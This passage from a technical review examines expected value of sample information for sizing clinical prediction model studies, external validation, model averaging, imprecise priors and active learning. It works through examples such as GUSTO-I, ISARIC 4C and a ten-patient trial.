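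Safari and colleagues place all three sample sizes on the steep part of the EVSI curve and conclude that going beyond 2,013 would still bring substantial improvements. But their curve counts patients added to the first 1,000, whereas the criteria give totals. A researcher aiming for 2,013 therefore needs only 1,013 more patients, which is lower on the curve, and meeting the other two criteria requires no new patients.

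At about 2,000 patients in total, more than half of the possible gain is still to come, but that is a weak reason to continue. Any EVSI curve looks steep when the vertical axis ends at its own EVPI, whether that is 89 true positives a year or a fraction of one. The slope therefore matters only in comparison with the cost of another patient.

The criteria also differ from EVSI in purpose. Legha, Ensor and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Sequential sample size calculations and learning curves safeguard the robust development* as targeting a model that is fit for purpose at least at the population level. A well-calibrated model can serve doctors who use different treatment thresholds, whereas the EVSI above applies only to doctors whose threshold is 1%.

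The criteria depend on guesses about the model's performance, which can be badly wrong. Legha and colleagues planned a model to predict kidney injury in intensive care, assuming a c-statistic of 0.78 (the probability that the model gives a patient who has the event a higher risk than one who doesn't). The criteria gave a sample size of 342 patients. When the researchers added patients 100 at a time, checking the model each time, they needed 1,100 to limit overfitting, largely because the true c-statistic was 0.67. With 0.67, the criteria would have given 994. They needed about 1,800 patients to also keep individual patients' predictions stable.

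Recruiting in steps protects a study against a wrong initial guess about the sample size, much as interim analyses do in a trial. However, under the rules for overfitting and stability, recruitment stops once the model is reliable enough, whether or not recruiting another 100 patients would be worth the cost.

### Validating a model without changing it

Validation data instead help the hospital decide whether to use a finished model, perhaps from another country, treat everyone or treat no one. Data from new patients can only show that one of these three strategies is better than the hospital thought, and don't improve the model's predictions.

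Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, note that net benefit at a given threshold depends on three unknowns: how common the event is, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags (sensitivity), and the share of other patients it does not flag (specificity). If each has a Beta prior, the calculation resembles the one for the ten-participant trial, with three Beta distributions to update instead of one and three strategies to choose from. Analysts can use the bootstrap instead if they have a pilot sample, or reweight random draws if the prior has no simple form.

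The researchers fitted a model to 17,796 GUSTO-I patients from outside the United States and assumed that 500 American patients were available to validate it. At a 2% threshold, validating it on another 1,000 patients was worth 806 true positives a year, and perfect information was worth 1,004. At 5% and 10%, perfect information was worth nothing, because the model already outperformed the alternatives by so much that no validation study could change the decision to use it.

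The value at 2% is high because the model and treating everyone were almost tied. Of the 500 patients, 43 died. The model missed two of them and spared 147 survivors from treatment. At this threshold a true positive is worth 49 false positives, so sparing 147 people is worth three true positives. Subtracting the two missed patients leaves the model ahead by one true positive.

With so few missed deaths, the prior matters a lot. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used flat Beta(1,1) priors. For sensitivity, this is equivalent to adding one imaginary death that the model flagged and one that it missed. This cuts the model's expected lead from one true positive in 500 patients to less than 0.1. With the bootstrap's own prior, which adds no imaginary patients, perfect information would be worth about 400 true positives a year instead of 1,004. Both priors are defensible, so a guideline panel should see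 both figures before it pays for a study.

These calculations assume that the hospital will use the model if it looks best on present evidence, but many hospitals won't use an unvalidated model at all. In the 12% example, the model is worth 33 more true positives per 1,000 patients than treating everyone. A validation study would be worth the full 33 if it led the hospital to switch to the model when it would otherwise have kept treating everyone. It would be worth nothing if the hospital were already sure of the model's advantage and ready to act.

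A small validation study can also make a good model look bad. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) measures the average gap between a GUSTO model's predicted risks and the observed ones in validation samples of different sizes. The gap for the same model fell from 13.0 per thousand to 4.4 per thousand as the sample grew from 500 patients to 32,000. With 500 patients, even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap of about 12 per thousand. A hospital that rejected models on this measure might discard a useful one.

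### How large a validation study should be

A value of 806 true positives can't be compared directly with a research budget. Sadatsafavi and colleagues could have converted it to money, but that would require a full economic model, and they think decision curves became popular partly because the method needs so few assumptions.

*Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) avoids the conversion by using *relative EVSI*, which is EVSI divided by EVPI. At the 2% threshold, the study of 1,000 heart attack patients has a relative EVSI of 80%. This makes studies of different diseases easy to compare, but a study with a high relative EVSI can still be worth almost nothing if the EVPI is small. The paper also gives a formula for the expected net benefit of sampling, with the effort of recruiting each patient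 expressed in true positives, but does not apply it.

Their case study uses ISARIC 4C, a British model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will get worse. They imagined validating it in London, which had not contributed to the model, and based the prior on results from eight other regions. The table compares the sample sizes from Riley's validation formulas, which assume the model's performance is known, with those that give a 90% chance of meeting each target.

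| What the study should establish | Riley's formulas | 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic | 359 | 399 |
| Ratio of observed to expected events | 425 | 522 |
| Calibration slope | 1,056 | 1,181 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 149 | 306 |

The *calibration slope* is one when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious. Of the two sample sizes in the last row, the one from Riley's formula is meant to give a precise estimate of net benefit, while the other, 306 patients, gives a 90% chance of identifying the best strategy.

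The researchers settled on 522 patients and dropped the target for the calibration slope, because increasing the sample to 1,181 would more than double the study for an expected gain of only 8.8% in net benefit. That is reasonable if the only decision is whether to use the model in London at a 20% threshold. A hospital that wants to tell patients their actual risk has more reason to keep the target.

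Aiming for a 90% chance of identifying the best strategy ignores how serious a mistake would be, as does minimizing the chance of picking the wrong treatment. EVSI takes this into account, which is partly why the researchers recommend it.

Unlike standard EVSI, their version can be negative, because it uses the earlier evidence to plan the study but assumes that London will then decide from the new data alone, as is usual practice. The discarded evidence includes information on the event rate equivalent to a sample of 281 patients. If London validated the model on 20 patients and ignored everything else, it could easily switch from a good strategy to a worse one. The 2024 method avoids this problem by combining old and new data.

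A research team may also have to choose whether to recruit patients to improve a model or to validate it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026) split the uncertainty in a model's measured performance into the parts caused by the limited training sample and the limited validation sample. In their case study, the training sample accounted for 12% of the variance of the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted risks) but 78% of the variance for the calibration slope. A team that cares about calibration would therefore reduce its uncertainty more by enlarging the training sample, and one that cares about the Brier score by enlarging the validation sample. However, reducing uncertainty has no decision value if the hospital would use the model whatever the new data showed.

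### Random forests, missing records and new hospitals

In principle, the algorithm of Safari and colleagues works with any model that an analyst can refit, but step 2 causes problems with flexible models. A deep random forest can nearly memorize the outcomes of 1,000 patients, so the "true" risks would be close to zero or one and the algorithm would greatly overestimate the value of more data.

*A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Whittle et al., 2025) proposes choosing the sample size by simulation. The researcher takes a plausible reference model from earlier studies, treats it as the truth, and simulates a large population from it. She then draws a training sample of a given size, fits a model with her planned method, and measures how much worse it performs than the reference model. Repeating this about 1,000 times shows what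 performance to expect at that sample size.

They applied the framework to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, with nine predictors and a 50% threshold. Their "relative value of sample information" is the fitted model's net benefit as a percentage of the reference model's. Despite the name, it is not EVSI divided by EVPI, because it includes benefit that the hospital could get with no data. About 68% of the women have a bad outcome, so treating everyone achieves 88% of the reference model's net benefit. The last two columns of the table correct for this by showing how much of the remaining 12 points each method gained.

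| Method | Published score, 75 women | Published score, 456 women | Share of the possible gain, 75 women | Share of the possible gain, 456 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 87.6% | 97.8% | none | 82% |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 91.4% | 97.4% | 28% | 78% |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 90.6% | 92.8% | 22% | 40% |
| Random forest, deep trees | 87.5% | 90.7% | none | 23% |

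Riley and colleagues warn that the high scores with 75 women reflect the choice of threshold, but they suggest that 75 might be acceptable to someone who wants a score of at least 80%. The hospital could reach that score without recruiting any women, by treating everyone. On the corrected scale, a sample of 456 women is worth far more than a sample of 75, and the choice of method matters about as much as the sample size.

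The random forests were at a disadvantage because the reference model was itself a logistic regression. Forests can detect interactions between predictors, but this simulated population had none. Riley and colleagues allow researchers to add interactions to the reference model, which would make the comparison fairer.

In *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to patients with incomplete records. They use EVPI to measure the net benefit lost to small samples and missing values. In their simulations, this loss increased with the share of incomplete records and decreased with sample size. When 60% of patients had a missing value, a model sometimes needed twice the usual sample to be as stable as one trained on complete data. As a rough adjustment, they suggest enlarging the usual sample with the formula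 that trial teams use for dropout.

In the intensive care example, missing data mattered much less. With 22% of the data missing and 2,836 patients, the usual methods of filling in gaps gave median calibration slopes of 0.88 or 0.89, compared with 0.89 for complete data. The main reason to recruit 4,254 or 5,672 patients instead was to be more certain that a single study would produce a well-calibrated model, and that certainty was also lacking when no data were missing.

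A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere often updates it with local patients. Safari and colleagues point out that their method also applies to these updates, whether the hospital adjusts only the average risk or refits the whole model, but they have not tested this. The two options probably need very different amounts of data. In the kidney injury example, 220 patients were enough to estimate the average risk to within five percentage points, while developing a new model required 1,100 to limit overfitting. A hospital could run the simulation for both kinds of update and compare the gains, since adjusting only the average risk may provide most of the benefit when the imported model already ranks patients well.

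## When the prior or the model is wrong

An analyst calculates EVSI from the same model that the new data are supposed to improve. If her prior gives too little probability to some possibility, few of the simulated studies will show it, and the calculated value of looking for it will be low.

In the running example, the prior for the response rate was Beta(2,3), which carries as much information as five patients. If the analyst had used Beta(20,30), the mean would still be 0.4 and the service would still reject the treatment today. But even if all ten trial patients responded, the mean would rise only to 30/60, the break-even point. No result could make adoption the better choice, so the trial's value would fall from £307.69 per patient to £0. The table gives values per patient for four priors with the same mean.

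| Prior | Equivalent number of patients | Chance that the true rate exceeds one half | EVSI, ten participants | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2,3) | 5 | 31% | £307.69 | £437.50 |
| Beta(4,6) | 10 | 25% | £101.51 | £238.28 |
| Beta(8,12) | 20 | 18% | £13.89 | £108.68 |
| Beta(20,30) | 50 | 8% | £0 | £24.26 |

If the decision affects 1,000 patients, perfect information is worth about £24,000 under the last prior, which is less than the £50,000 it costs to set up any trial. Under the first prior, the best trial has an expected net benefit of about £274,000.

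Either prior could be the right one. If 50 comparable patients have already taken the treatment and 20 of them responded, £0 is correct and the small trial would waste money. The prior is overconfident if the analyst counted those patients in full even though, for example, they took a higher dose or came from a very different health system. A prior that is too wide causes the opposite error. The flat priors, for example, more than doubled the estimated value of perfect information from validating the heart attack model.

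### Uncertainty about the model's form

Wider priors on the inputs don't help if the model has the wrong form, such as a survival curve of the wrong shape. One remedy is *model averaging*, in which the analyst gives each candidate model a probability, and each simulation run draws a model, then its inputs, then the data. Vervaart and colleagues did this with four survival curves, and the value of longer follow-up rose by three quarters.

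The effect can be larger when the candidates favour different decisions. Suppose one review of the evidence supports Beta(2,3) and another supports Beta(3,2), which has a mean of 0.6. The ten-participant trial is worth £308 per patient under either. Giving the two reviews equal weight produces exactly Beta(2,2), which raises the trial's value to £787. The value rises because the options are now tied, so any majority among the participants is useful, whereas under either review alone one option is clearly ahead and the trial has to overturn that lead.

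The result of model averaging depends on the weights given to the models. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) concludes that averaging helps when structural uncertainty is moderate, the candidate models imply substantially different effects, and the loss is sensitive to the difference. It also warns that averaging with overconfident probabilities might do worse than a robust choice of one model. Averaging is also limited to the models on the analyst's list.

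The second remedy is a *discrepancy term*, an uncertain quantity added to the model to represent the gap between its output and the truth. Jackson and colleagues cite Strong, Oakley and Chilcott's work on this approach. Suppose the analyst thinks her payoff formula could be off by around £1,000 per patient in either direction, for reasons unrelated to the response rate. She adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £1,000.

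The EVPI rises from £437.50 to £511 because the size of the model's error is also uncertain. The trial's EVSI stays at £307.69, since its participants provide no information about that error. Learning the size of the error alone would be worth £83 per patient, which is the most the service should spend on a better model if it runs no trial. The £1,000 figure is the weak point because it has to come from judgement.

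### When a classifier chooses its own training data

An active learner uses its model both to choose data and to learn from them, so a fault in the model can do harm at both steps. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested this with a learner that modeled the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² as a straight line.

If the true relationship is a straight line, the most informative places to measure are the two ends of the range, here −4 and 4. But the truth here is a curve, and the line joining its two end points has an average squared error of 34 across the range, compared with 5.7 for the best straight line. A reasonable number of randomly placed measurements would give a line close to the best one.

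In the experiments, choosing measurements for their information gave about the same error as choosing at random when the model had the right form. When the model had the wrong form, the error was larger than with random choice and varied widely between runs. Tang and colleagues propose a score that multiplies information by two factors. One favours measurements that resemble the cases to predict, and the other favours places where correcting the learner's current error should offset the error built into the model.

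This score did best in the paper's main comparisons, but it did worse than random choice under some settings, and the paper leaves how to choose them to later work. The theorem behind the last factor is also false as stated, because it uses the size of the gap between two predictions but not its direction, and a gap in the wrong direction increases the error. The support for the method is therefore mostly experimental.

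Even a classifier of the right form gives poor probabilities at first, because it has been trained on few labels. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) measures the average gap between a classifier's confidence in its predictions and its accuracy. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the gap was 0.287 when the learner chose its first labels and between 0.035 and 0.060 at the end, depending on the selection rule.

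Early mistakes can persist because they affect which labels the learner buys next. Suppose the first few labels lead the classifier to give 11 similar messages a 0.98 probability of being urgent, when the correct figure is 0.6. The expected cost of errors on all 11 is then £1.10 according to the classifier's probabilities, but £22 according to the correct ones. Since a label costs £2, more than the £1.10 it could appear to save, the learner never buys one from this group.

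*Selective Data Acquisition for Machine Learning*, by Attenberg, Melville and colleagues, points out that a learner often estimates the benefit of acquiring more data by testing on the training data it already has. Because the learner selected those data, they may be quite unlike the cases it will face, and the estimates can, at worst, be arbitrarily wrong.

Recalibrating the classifier may not help on unfamiliar data, where accurate uncertainty estimates matter most. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of materials, leaving out every compound that contained fluorine. For one property, the average error was about 30 times as large on compounds with fluorine (1.091) as on familiar ones (0.036). The researchers corrected the models' uncertainty estimates using familiar compounds, then used those estimates to choose unfamiliar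 compounds to learn from. This generally required no less data than choosing at random or using the uncorrected estimates.

### Recent experiments in which random choice did better

*Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) trained a network to predict blood flow from a growing set of examples. Random selection gave the best results with 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples, but the active rules were significantly better with 64 and 128. Poor early estimates may explain why random selection did better at first. Frey's EPIG rule also needed about 60 labels before it performed best. A learner could therefore select its first few dozen examples at random, although the right number will differ between problems.

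The choice of loss can also reverse the ranking of two methods. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), a study of car window seal design, compares active learning at its most efficient stage, with about 76,000 labels, to the best random sample, with 60,000. Active learning had a 37% lower squared error (0.0164 against 0.0260) but a 25% higher absolute error (0.0628 against 0.0503). It presumably avoided large mistakes and made more small ones, so which method is better depends on how much worse a large mistake is than a small one.

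Plain random choice can be too weak a baseline for judging active learning. *nnActive* (2025) compares rules for choosing which pieces of three-dimensional medical scans to label. Every active rule beat plain random choice, but most did not reliably beat a random rule that drew two thirds of its pieces from areas containing the structures of interest. Much of the apparent benefit of active learning may therefore have come from avoiding empty background, which can be done without estimating a label's value.

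Selection may also have little left to improve. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares active and random selection of answer pairs for training language models, with another model judging which answer in each pair was better. Active selection took about 20.2 times as long per round as random selection. It did not meaningfully improve how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers, and with one of the stronger judges it did worse than random selection.

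Active choice did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. In training for harmlessness, random choice lowered its scores on general tests by an average of about 10 or 12 percentage points, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed. Active choice kept the average change within half a point. Oh and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters and one selection rule. That rule picks pairs where the model already rates one answer far above the other, so the results provide little evidence about how EVSI would have performed.

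### Reporting a range of values

When the evidence supports several priors, an analyst could calculate the value under each and report the lowest and highest. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) develops this idea and applies it to a version of the chemotherapy model used to compare the four fast methods. Three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of the death rate in hospital give 12 priors. The EVPI is £329 per patient under the reference prior and ranges from £84 to £514 across all 12.

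The highest EVPI under any of the 12 priors is £349. The £514 figure comes from a mixture of two of them, weighted 0.37 and 0.63, under which the two treatments are tied. Likewise, the trial was worth more under the average of the two reviews above than under either one. For EVPI, the lowest value always occurs at one of the original priors, and a short optimization finds the highest. EVSI has no such general rule, so an analyst who checks only the listed priors can miss either end of the range. Across the 12 priors, a trial with 2,000 patients per arm was worth between £78 and £339.

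A decision maker can compare the range with the value that would justify the research.

| Value needed per patient | Conclusion from the reference prior | Conclusion from the range |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | worthwhile | worthwhile under every prior |
| £250 | worthwhile | depends on the prior |
| £800 | not worthwhile | not worthwhile under any prior |

These conclusions are about perfect information, so they can rule a study out, but to approve one a funder needs the range of EVSI minus the study's cost. The decision can also depend on whether the set includes mixtures of the priors. If the research had to be worth at least £400, none of the 12 priors would support it, but some mixtures would. Including mixtures makes sense if the truth might lie between the priors, and less sense if the priors describe rival theories of which only one can be right.

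When the range extends above and below the required value, the next step is to find the assumption responsible. In the chemotherapy model, the estimate of the treatment's effect also determines which treatment looks better today, so the analyst should re-examine the evidence for that estimate first.

In the running example, the ten-participant trial costs £70 for each of the 1,000 future patients. It is worth running under Beta(4,6) but not under Beta(8,12), so the committee has to decide whether the existing evidence is closer to ten patients' worth of data or twenty. That question is easier to discuss than a whole probability distribution. If the committee can't agree, it could start with a small study that can be expanded later.

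A cautious decision maker might instead choose the option with the best expected payoff under its least favourable prior. Perfect information in the chemotherapy model is worth £189 to this decision maker. Iskandar shows that in other problems, such a value can lie above the entire range, because the least favourable prior may differ before and after the information arrives.

If the set of priors is too narrow, the range gives false reassurance, and if it is too broad, the range is wide enough to support any decision. Iskandar recommends ordinary model averaging when the analyst can defend the weights, and a range otherwise.

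### Checks and what a failure points to

Some checks need only the model, and others need data. Iskandar ran the first two checks in the table on the chemotherapy model, and the estimates passed both, within random error.

| Check | Likely causes of a failure |
|---|---|
| EVSI is no higher than the EVPPI of the inputs studied, which is no higher than the EVPI | Too few inner draws, an overfitted regression, or different priors in the calculations |
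| EVSI does not fall as the sample grows | Random error, a summary statistic that loses information, or a decision rule that ignores earlier evidence |
| EVSI is similar for different random seeds | Too few simulated data sets |
| EVSI leads to the same decision under every plausible prior | Disagreement about the evidence, which more computing cannot settle |
| The acquisition function beats random choice on held-out data | A wrong model, a mismatched loss, poor early labels, or little left to learn |

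The last check needs several random runs. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported performance of random choice varies by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, so one unlucky random run could make a useless rule look good. The held-out examples should come from the cases that the classifier will face, and the learner should not help choose them.

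The model can also be checked once data arrive. Parsons and colleagues divide the improvement the data brought, judged with all the evidence, by the improvement expected beforehand. If the model is right, this ratio averages one. A ratio much higher than one suggests a conflict between the data and the model, or a recording error. Ratios close to zero for most parts of a data set can mean that the model overstates the uncertainty.

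Suppose nine of the ten participants respond, and the service wants an accurate estimate of the response rate. Under Beta(20,30), the estimate moves from 0.40 to 0.48. The square of that change is 8.9 times its expected value, compared with 4.2 times under Beta(2,3). The probability of nine or more responses was 0.4% under Beta(20,30) and 4% under Beta(2,3), so the result is a good reason to doubt the Beta(20,30) prior. An analyst can also use this check before a new trial by comparing each existing source of data with the rest.

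None of the checks on the calculation would have caught the overconfident prior. With Beta(20,30), the EVSI of £0 is below the EVPI of £24, the EVSI never falls as the trial grows, and an accurate simulation gives nearly the same answer with every seed. Trying other priors reveals the problem only if the analyst includes a weaker one, and all of her priors may rest on the same flawed study.

If the same person labelled the training and held-out messages and misunderstood what counts as urgent, the classifier will score well on the held-out data while repeating the mistake. A health service rarely has anything comparable to held-out data, because it runs one trial and doesn't find out what another design would have shown. If the company has put the wrong price on a missed urgent message, its calculations could pass every check in the table and still lead it to buy the wrong labels.
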